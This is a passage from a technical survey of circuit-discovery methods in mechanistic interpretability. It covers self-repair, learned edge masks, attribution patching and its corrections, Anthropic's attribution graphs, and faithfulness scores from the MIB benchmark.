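Self-repair is the most interesting of the four objections. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They examined how the eight backup heads with the largest direct influence behave in a normal run. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two favoured the repeated name. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

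A simplified example shows why this is a problem. Suppose head A writes the answer "Mary" and adds 3.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing when A is present but adds 2.8 when A is removed. The rest of the model adds 0.5, so the normal total is 3.5. Removing A lowers the total only to 3.3, although A contributed 3.0 of the original 3.5.

| Question | How to measure it | Head A | Head B |
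|---|---|---|---|
| What wrote the answer in this run? | Route share, treating each output as a single number | 0.86 | 0 |
| How much did the head add directly? | Path patching from the head straight to the logits | 3.0 | 0 |
| Would the output change without it? | Remove it and let later heads respond | 0.2 | 0 |
| Would the output change if the other head were already missing? | Compare removing both heads with removing only the other | 3.0 | 2.8 |

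Mueller calls this situation preemption, a term from the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

Ferrando and Voita are right that self-repair doesn't affect routes, since extracting a route doesn't involve intervening on the model. But a route can't reveal the backup head, B. Someone who wanted to stop the model from naming Mary would need to know about B, because removing A alone would have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only by disabling the name movers and searching again.

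Self-repair also doesn't distort every kind of patching. In the table's second row, path patching changes only what A sends directly to the logits. Head B still receives A's original output, so it doesn't compensate. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the name movers before they discovered the backups.

Mueller also describes overdetermination, in which A and B are both active and either alone would be enough to produce the effect. Removing one then has little effect, so testing heads one at a time could miss both. A route would include both if their shares were large enough, which is a possible advantage, but nobody had demonstrated such overdetermination in a large language model when Mueller wrote. In these models, several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any of them has a measurable effect.

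A large share may not identify a real cause. In the example, A produced the answer by assumption. In a real model, the routes method relies on how closely a vector resembles the sum it is added to, and Mueller warns that such similarity may not identify the edges that matter causally. Mueller compares routes to a theory in which a cause passes some conserved quantity to its effect, but leaves open what that quantity would be in a transformer.

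Measuring every component by its effect on the final output has its own drawback, because it can miss the intermediate steps that produce an important feature. In Mueller's example, a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small open model, included an internal feature that promotes the next number. No edges led into that feature, so the circuit did not explain how it arose. Mueller repeated the search with this feature's activation as the outcome instead of the predicted word. The new circuit contained earlier features that detect individual numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Routes score edges locally, so they are more likely to keep such intermediate steps, along with irrelevant side branches.

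### Different inputs, different circuits

Even within a single task, the circuit found depends on the sentences used to find it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studies this with ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt from one forward pass. For each head that attends to a token, ACC++ looks for earlier components whose contributions, if removed, would push the attention weight below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads it has found. This is still a counterfactual test, but it tests what made a head attend where it did and needs no counterfactual prompt.

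They applied it to indirect object sentences with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by wording.

One of GPT-2's name movers, head 9.9, appeared in the representative circuits of both clusters but received very different signals. When the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary … John", four heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When the repeated name comes second, the mark would point to the wrong name, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the clusters don't depend on them. If the descriptions are right, averaging a circuit over both orders merges two ways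 of finding the answer, as does counting how often each head appears in routes.

However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each input contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The counterfactual input replaced the repeated five words with other random words, leaving no pattern to continue.

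They divided the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control drawn from all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate text samples in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. This took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten hours per circuit, which supports Ferrando and Voita's complaint about how much compute patching takes.

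The table gives the average overlap between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) and their accuracy at the copying task:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
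| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Overlap was low even within a band. In the largest model, two circuits for the same task and band shared well under half of their combined edges.

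Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked for what the circuits had in common. In the models above 70M, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also took the edges common to all five conditions and added those they had labelled specific to one band. Accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. This result is harder to interpret, because the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included everything else in the circuit, not just the edges unique to one band.

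An experiment on the full models, independent of the extracted circuits, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sentence in another band. In the models above 70M parameters, the output switched to the other sentence's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both sentences came from the same band.

To check that the test did not always find the same mechanism, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, disabling attention heads and feed-forward blocks confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model. The circuits for the two rules in these six models had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can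 therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. When several edges can do the same job, ACDC has to keep only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. They recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that recur. They also found that looser testing can hide the problem. If a test restores every outgoing edge of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the common core rises by 0.22 to 0.85.

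A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement again found that circuits with different edges worked across bands. The original band had a statistically significant advantage in only one of the five models. These results all come from a single family of fairly small models. The circuits also don't distinguish between token positions, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions and the tests would not detect it.

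Routes avoid one source of this variation because their shares come from an intact run, so an edge's score doesn't depend on which other edges a search has already removed. But two routes can still differ when the underlying mechanism is the same, so the heads that became less important with the "00" template may not indicate a different mechanism. A better test for a difference in mechanism is to take a circuit found on one set of inputs and run it on another.

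Hanna and colleagues had already tested the greater-than circuit on several kinds of text. It kept 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on sentences about price ranges. It kept only 67.8% on lists of increasing years, but adding one feed-forward block and two attention heads to the circuit raised this to 90.3%.

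## Other ways to weight an edge: learned masks, gradients and feature graphs

The information flow routes method keeps an edge if its vector is close enough to the sum it enters. Measuring this closeness takes little compute, but it does not test whether the prediction depends on the edge. Some researchers instead train a mask that removes as many edges as possible without changing the output. Others use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. Researchers at Anthropic replace parts of the model with units that are easier to interpret and measure how much each unit adds to the next.

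### Learning what to leave out

Nicola De Cao, Michael Schlichtkrull and Ivan Titov, who worked at the universities of Amsterdam and Edinburgh, began with input tokens. One can call a token irrelevant if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged, and then search for the smallest set of tokens that is enough to produce the same prediction. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the number of possible sets doubles with each additional token and that the smallest set can be misleading.

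Their example is a small network that reads a row of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, keeping a single 8 is enough to preserve it, so the search discards every other digit. But the network is right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. A token can therefore turn out to be dispensable even though the model used it, a problem they call hindsight bias.

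Their method, DiffMask, trains a small second network to decide which tokens to drop. Each token has a gate $z_i$, which is 1 if the token stays and 0 if a learned placeholder vector $b$ replaces it:

$$\hat{x}_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b$$

The second network predicts the gates from the first model's internal vectors. The first model then runs again on the masked input. Training adjusts the second network and the placeholder, but not the model under study, to solve

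$$\min\;\sum_{x}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\hat{x})\big)\le m$$

The first part counts the open gates. The constraint keeps the difference $D$ between the original and masked outputs below a tolerance $m$. In practice, a weight on the constraint grows while $D$ is above $m$ and shrinks once it falls below.

A count of open gates has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until a gate flips and then jumps. DiffMask therefore draws each gate's value at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but sometimes a value in between. The expected count then changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient training works.

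DiffMask's second network uses the same parameters for every example and predicts the mask from what the model has computed so far, so it can't pick out the one 8 that happens to be enough. In the digit task, DiffMask gave equal credit to all the 8s and 1s once the model had combined the digits with the question. For the internal vectors, its attributions diverged from the known correct ones by an average of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both exact search and integrated gradients.

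### From tokens to edges

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, applied the same idea to edges. Graph neural networks pass vectors, called messages, along the edges of a graph such as a syntax tree. The method, GraphMask, gives each message $m_{u,v}$ from node $u$ to node $v$ its own gate in every layer:

$$\tilde{m}_{u,v}=z_{u,v}\,m_{u,v}+(1-z_{u,v})\,b,\qquad z_{u,v}=g(h_u,h_v,m_{u,v})$$

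Here $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the vectors at the two nodes, and $g$ is a small network trained on many examples.

They tested GraphMask on a network that had learned to compare the numbers of edges of two colours, so the correct attribution was again known. Exact search found only 17% of the edges that the network had to count. GraphMask found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it kept were correct. When they optimised the gates separately for each example instead of predicting them, the share of edges found fell to 26%.

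On a question-answering model, GraphMask removed 73% of the edges and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Gates optimised for each example again distributed the remaining edges differently, with 91% in the top layer and 0.4% in the bottom layer. Yet removing the whole bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. This is good evidence that hindsight bias also affects real models, and that a small subgraph can preserve the output while misrepresenting the computation.

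They also studied a model for semantic role labelling, which means identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. GraphMask kept 4% of the model's messages, and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by 0.62 points. The model has its own gates, which scale each message. Removing the 42% of messages with the lowest gate values lowered F1 by 16.1%. As in the argument over attention weights, a low value did not mean that a message was unimportant.

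De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, built on both methods but reversed their goal by looking for the smallest set of units whose replacement would *change* a prediction. They also learned the replacement values. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,300 hidden units. Replacing five units at the subject reversed the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb in 88.8% of sentences. An extra training term discouraged changes to the model's other predictions.

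### Masks as a circuit-finding method

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trained gates on the connections between a transformer's components. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its value on the counterfactual input, component $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)$$

A closed gate patches an edge instead of deleting it, so the mask measures the edge's importance relative to the patched value. Training brings the circuit's output as close as possible to the full model's while closing a target share of the gates. The method rounds every gate to 0 or 1 after training.

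They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC, the step-by-step search that Ferrando and Voita also used for comparison, and with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients. On indirect object sentences with 30 different wordings, all three methods removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. The table shows how far each circuit's output differed from the full model's, measured by KL divergence, where lower is better:

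| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69, so only Edge Pruning did better than chance here. Its running time hardly grew because the number of training steps stayed the same. EAP is still much faster on small datasets.

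Edge Pruning also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating logical expressions when the prompt gave an instruction. This circuit scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave solved examples instead, the method found a circuit of 1,464 edges, 653 of which were also in the first circuit. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

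Unlike GraphMask, Edge Pruning learns one fixed set of gates for a whole task. This prevents it from fitting each sentence separately, but also from showing how the computation differs between sentences. Like any trained mask, it finds a set of edges that is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but there may be several such sets. Twelve runs with different random starting values gave almost equally faithful circuits, but any two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges.

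Bhaskar and colleagues took their random gates from a 2018 pruning paper by Christos Louizos and colleagues. The Amsterdam group had also used that paper, but Bhaskar and colleagues do not cite the Amsterdam work. DiscoGP, introduced by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), is directly linked to it. Their paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, lists a 2022 paper by De Cao and colleagues among earlier mask-learning methods and follows it in testing whether the model fails at the task once the circuit is removed.

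DiscoGP makes this test part of its training. One term rewards a circuit that preserves the model's answers, and another rewards a remainder (the rest of the model) that does no better than guessing. This should help with self-repair, because a mask that only has to preserve the output can leave out backup heads, and the remainder would then still perform the task. DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros, despite the usual objections to doing so, because Yu and colleagues argue that the counterfactual values used in patching let too much information through.

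According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), methods that optimise all edges together tend to outperform heuristic ones. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) returns to predicting the mask by training a graph neural network on known circuits from several models and tasks, then using it to predict circuits for new ones.

### Estimating a patch from the gradient

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when one treats heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes, so patching them one at a time is slow. EAP estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

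$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to what $v$ receives. The loss is simply the task measure, such as the logit difference, with its sign reversed. The score assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from $z_u$ to $z'_u$. Like patching, it gives zero to an edge that carries the same vector on both inputs.

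*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) credits EAP to Neel Nanda. Bhaskar and colleagues credit Nanda with the general idea of using gradients to estimate the effects of patches, but credit EAP itself to Aaquib Syed and colleagues.

The gradient can badly misestimate the effect of patching if the loss is flat at the original input. Suppose a later component responds to $z$ only up to a value of 1, so the task score is $\min(z,1)$. Let $z$ be 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $z=3$ is zero, so EAP would rate the edge as irrelevant.

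Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has essentially the same formula as gradient × input. Attribution researchers had already found this flaw there and corrected it with integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues therefore applied the same correction to edges and called the result EAP-IG. It averages the gradient over $m$ points between the counterfactual input $z'$ and the original $z$:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big)$$

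Here $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the token vectors at the start of the model. In the example above, if the component's output changes linearly with the input, its values at five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the estimated change is $-3\times0.2=-0.6$. Ten points give an estimate of −0.9, and the true change is −1. Hanna and colleagues used five points.

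Averaging also allows a more general measure of the effect, the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs. EAP can't use this measure because the original output's divergence from itself is zero, and so is the gradient there. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that all these versions still need a matching counterfactual input, which information flow routes do not need.

### Overlap is not faithfulness

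Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They kept each circuit's edges intact, patched all the others and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 matches the full model's performance, and 0 matches its performance on the counterfactual input.

On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits scored about zero until they had 1,000 edges. With 100 or 200 edges, EAP selected heads with no connection back to the input, and removing these left the circuit empty. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first feed-forward block, which the circuit needs. EAP-IG also beat EAP by about 0.1 on greater-than for small circuits, and by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On the indirect object task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from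 real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

Surprisingly, EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true patching effects than EAP's. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better. For finding a circuit, this ranking matters more than the average error does, since most edges are nearly irrelevant.

Many earlier papers judged a method by how much its circuit overlapped with a published one. To test this practice, Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. On average, node overlap tracked faithfulness closely, with a correlation of 0.86. But the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other *gems*") had a node overlap of 0.58, and the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

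Part of the reason is that the category circuit is much larger. Overlap is the same in both directions, but a large circuit may contain what a small one needs while the small one lacks what the large one needs. Overlap also counts all edges equally. If a behaviour depends on a single chain of ten edges, a circuit with nine of them has an overlap of 0.9 but may not work at all.

This finding limits what Ferrando and Voita's comparison with published circuits can show. A route that contains the known heads may still fail to reproduce the prediction. Hanna and colleagues would have liked to include routes in their tests, but the two papers appeared at about the same time and there was no public implementation.

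### Where the gradient estimate goes wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the error in more detail, mostly for individual heads and neurons rather than edges. If patching changes a component's output by $\delta$, the difference between the true effect and the gradient estimate is

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output score and measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Earlier corrections looked at the curvature of the patched component, such as a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.04. Using the local curvature as a correction gave errors of over 750%, worse than no correction.

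Computing all of $H$ would be far too expensive, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass. Adding the first term of the error to the original estimate gives a one-step correction. For large changes, one can split $\delta$ into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

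| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction can change which heads a circuit includes. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, but the gradient estimate of that effect was 4.4 times too small, so the head ranked 27th. One step of correction moved it up to 12th.

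The factual recall results fit the theory less well. Gradients taken along the whole path from one value to the other should add up to the exact effect, so more steps should bring the error towards zero. But on Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients both left an error of about 40.6%. This match suggests that something besides curvature, perhaps a mismatch in what the scores compare, accounts for much of the remaining error.

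Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde{R}=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

where $M$ is the output score. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. This is good enough for choosing which components to patch properly. The score can't detect every problem, since in the $\min(z,1)$ example both the gradient and the curvature are zero at the original input.

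### Graphs of features

Heads and feed-forward blocks each do many unrelated things, so a graph of them can be hard to interpret even if its edges are right. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use smaller units called features. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the feed-forward blocks from a large set of features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a sport. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later feed-forward outputs.

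The transcoder only approximates the feed-forward blocks. When its largest version replaced them in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors as separate nodes and, as ALTI and routes do, hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scale fixed. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, though it may respond differently to changes.

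With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct paths from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The weights entering a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. They can be negative, and an edge counts only the part of a vector that the next feature uses. This avoids a problem with rollout, which passes on all of a vector's contents in proportion.

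The three vectors from the earlier ALTI example show how much the choice of score matters. Suppose $(3,0)$, $(-2.5,0)$ and $(0.5,1)$ enter a node, and a feature reads only the first coordinate of their sum, so its input is 1. On the counterfactual input, the first vector stays the same, the second becomes $(0,0)$ and the third becomes $(0.5,0)$. If the feature's input is the output of interest, the methods give:

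| Vector | ALTI share | EAP (estimated change if patched) | Smallest mask that keeps the output | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 0 | 0 | drop | 3 |
| $(-2.5,0)$ | 0 | 2.5 | keep | −2.5 |
| $(0.5,1)$ | 1 | 0 | drop | 0.5 |

ALTI gives all the credit to the vector that adds least to what the feature reads. EAP and the mask identify the only vector whose first coordinate changes. The attribution graph shows what each vector added or subtracted in this run, without using a counterfactual.

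Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output logits, counting indirect effects, whereas information flow routes use only local scores. With the default settings, the pruned graph has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand before interpreting it.

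Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs follow essentially the same logic as an earlier method from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues. That method extends computational paths one step at a time, keeps those with the highest attributions and merges them into a graph. Ameisen and colleagues cite the 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues for fixing attention patterns.

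### Checking the graph by changing features

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by intervening on the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=". The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers set the features for a number ending in 6 to the opposite of their normal values, a stronger intervention than switching them off. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the idea that the paths are separate.

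These tests hold the attention patterns at their original values, so they can't show whether a feature matters by changing where a head attends. The graph leaves out this effect too, as do information flow routes. In another example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention, which the method would not capture.

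A transcoder also takes a lot of compute to train, and a graph can only be as good as its features, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Routes need no extra training, so they are easier to apply to a new model.

### The open library

Researchers outside Anthropic can produce attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library. Michael Hanna, who had worked on the greater-than circuit and EAP-IG, developed it with Mateusz Piotrowski in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes uses such as studying multi-step reasoning in the small open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

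The *circuit-tracer* library needs a model with trained transcoders. It computes the direct effects between features, input tokens and logits, and displays the graph in a browser. According to its PyPI page, users can also test a graph by setting features to any value and seeing how the output changes. Decode Research built a version that requires no programming for the website Neuronpedia. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published joint replications and extensions of the method there.

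Hanna's career links the Amsterdam research to Anthropic's tools, but this does not show that attribution graphs developed from information flow routes or learned masks. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attribution graphs as well suited to finding the circuit a model uses for a single prompt.

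## Faithfulness: does the extracted graph do what the model does?

Hanna and colleagues would have liked to include information flow routes in their tests of gradient methods. The following year, a larger group that included Hanna compared the two in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). They measured how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the extracted circuit is active. The routes did far worse than the gradient methods, and on some models worse than circuits chosen at random.

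### What survives ablation

Circuit faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. To ablate a component is to replace its output with another value, which in MIB comes from a counterfactual input. The formula is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(N)$ is the logit difference in the full model, $m(C)$ the difference with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with everything ablated. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.5 logits, the fully ablated model by 0.5 and the circuit by 2.9. The circuit's faithfulness is then $2.4/3.0=0.8$.

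The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit scores above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative mover heads in the indirect object task. It scores below 0 if it keeps those components and leaves out the ones that support the right answer. The deletion tests for ALTI apply a similar idea to input words instead of components.

### One curve, two scores

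The complete model always has a faithfulness of 1, so the score means little without the size of the circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges,

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\qquad\text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

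The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It is useful for finding the components that help the model answer correctly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. This metric is the better fit when the goal is to find every component that affects the answer, including those that make a correct answer less likely.

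CPR has no upper limit, so a high score can be misleading: a circuit can raise it by overshooting the model's behaviour. EAP-IG-inputs, the version of integrated gradients for edges described earlier, scored 3.20 for Gemma-2 on indirect objects, which means that its circuits on average favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. The method with the higher CPR owed most of its lead to such overshooting, and its values of 1 − CMD totalled only 1.0, compared with 9.1 for the other.

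If no circuit scores higher than the full model, CPR and CMD add up to 1. They do for information flow routes in nine of MIB's eleven combinations, so CMD alone is enough to describe how routes performed.

Both scores depend mainly on very large circuits. Mueller and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines, so the circuit with half of all edges gets 40% of the total weight, the complete model gets 25%, and the circuit with a fifth of the edges gets 20%. The circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer, which are the ones a person could hope to read, get about 7% in total.

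With these weights, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the complete model gets a CMD of 0.75. One that recovers nothing with up to a fifth of the edges and about 83% with half of them gets 0.42. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) therefore uses the area under the curve only to measure partial recovery. To compare circuit sizes, it reports the smallest circuit that reaches a set level of faithfulness, such as 85%.

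### How Mueller and colleagues adapted routes

The benchmark covers GPT-2 small and three newer open models: Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and questions from ARC, a school-level science test with an easy and a challenge set. Mueller and colleagues kept only the tasks that each model could do.

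Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual. In the indirect-object task, a third name replaces the second mention of the repeated name. For example, in a sentence about Nick and John, "Nick offered a nail to" becomes "Bob offered a nail to". In the arithmetic task, both numbers change. In the multiple-choice tasks, the answers change places or get different letters.

All methods had to produce scores for the same kind of graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Mueller and colleagues adapted the route formula to it as follows:

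$$\text{imp}(u,v)=\frac{\max(\lVert a_v\rVert_1-\lVert a_u-a_v\rVert_1,\,0)}{\sum_{u'}\max(\lVert a_v\rVert_1-\lVert a_{u'}-a_v\rVert_1,\,0)}$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of component $u$, $a_v$ is the input to component $v$, and the sum covers every component that feeds into $v$. This is ALTI's formula applied to a different graph. Ferrando and Voita trace one prompt at a time through nodes for each token position, and most of a node's share usually comes through the residual edge. The benchmark's graph has no token positions, and it has no residual edges because it connects each component directly to every later one.

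Most methods in the benchmark build a circuit by taking the highest-scoring edges. This doesn't work for routes because the scores entering each component add up to 1. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head receives only the token vectors, so its one incoming edge has a score of 1. The final logits receive 157 vectors, so their scores average about 0.006. Taking the highest scores would fill the circuit with early edges that never connect to the output.

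Mueller and colleagues therefore used a greedy search that starts from the logits and adds the highest-scoring connected edge at each step. Kervadec and colleagues later used the same kind of search. It keeps the circuit connected, but the imbalance remains because, once the search reaches an early component, it picks that component's few high-scoring edges before the many low-scoring ones near the output. The original method applies its threshold to each node separately, so keeping edges at one node doesn't leave fewer for the others. The adaptation may therefore explain some of the poor result.

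### The results

The table gives CMD (lower is better) on the public test set. The random circuits come from random edge scores, averaged over three runs. The column "EAP with averages" gives EAP's results with average values instead of the counterfactual input, which helps judge whether the test is fair to routes.

| Task | Model | Random | Routes | EAP with averages | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
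| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object | Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Object colours | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
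| Object colours | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

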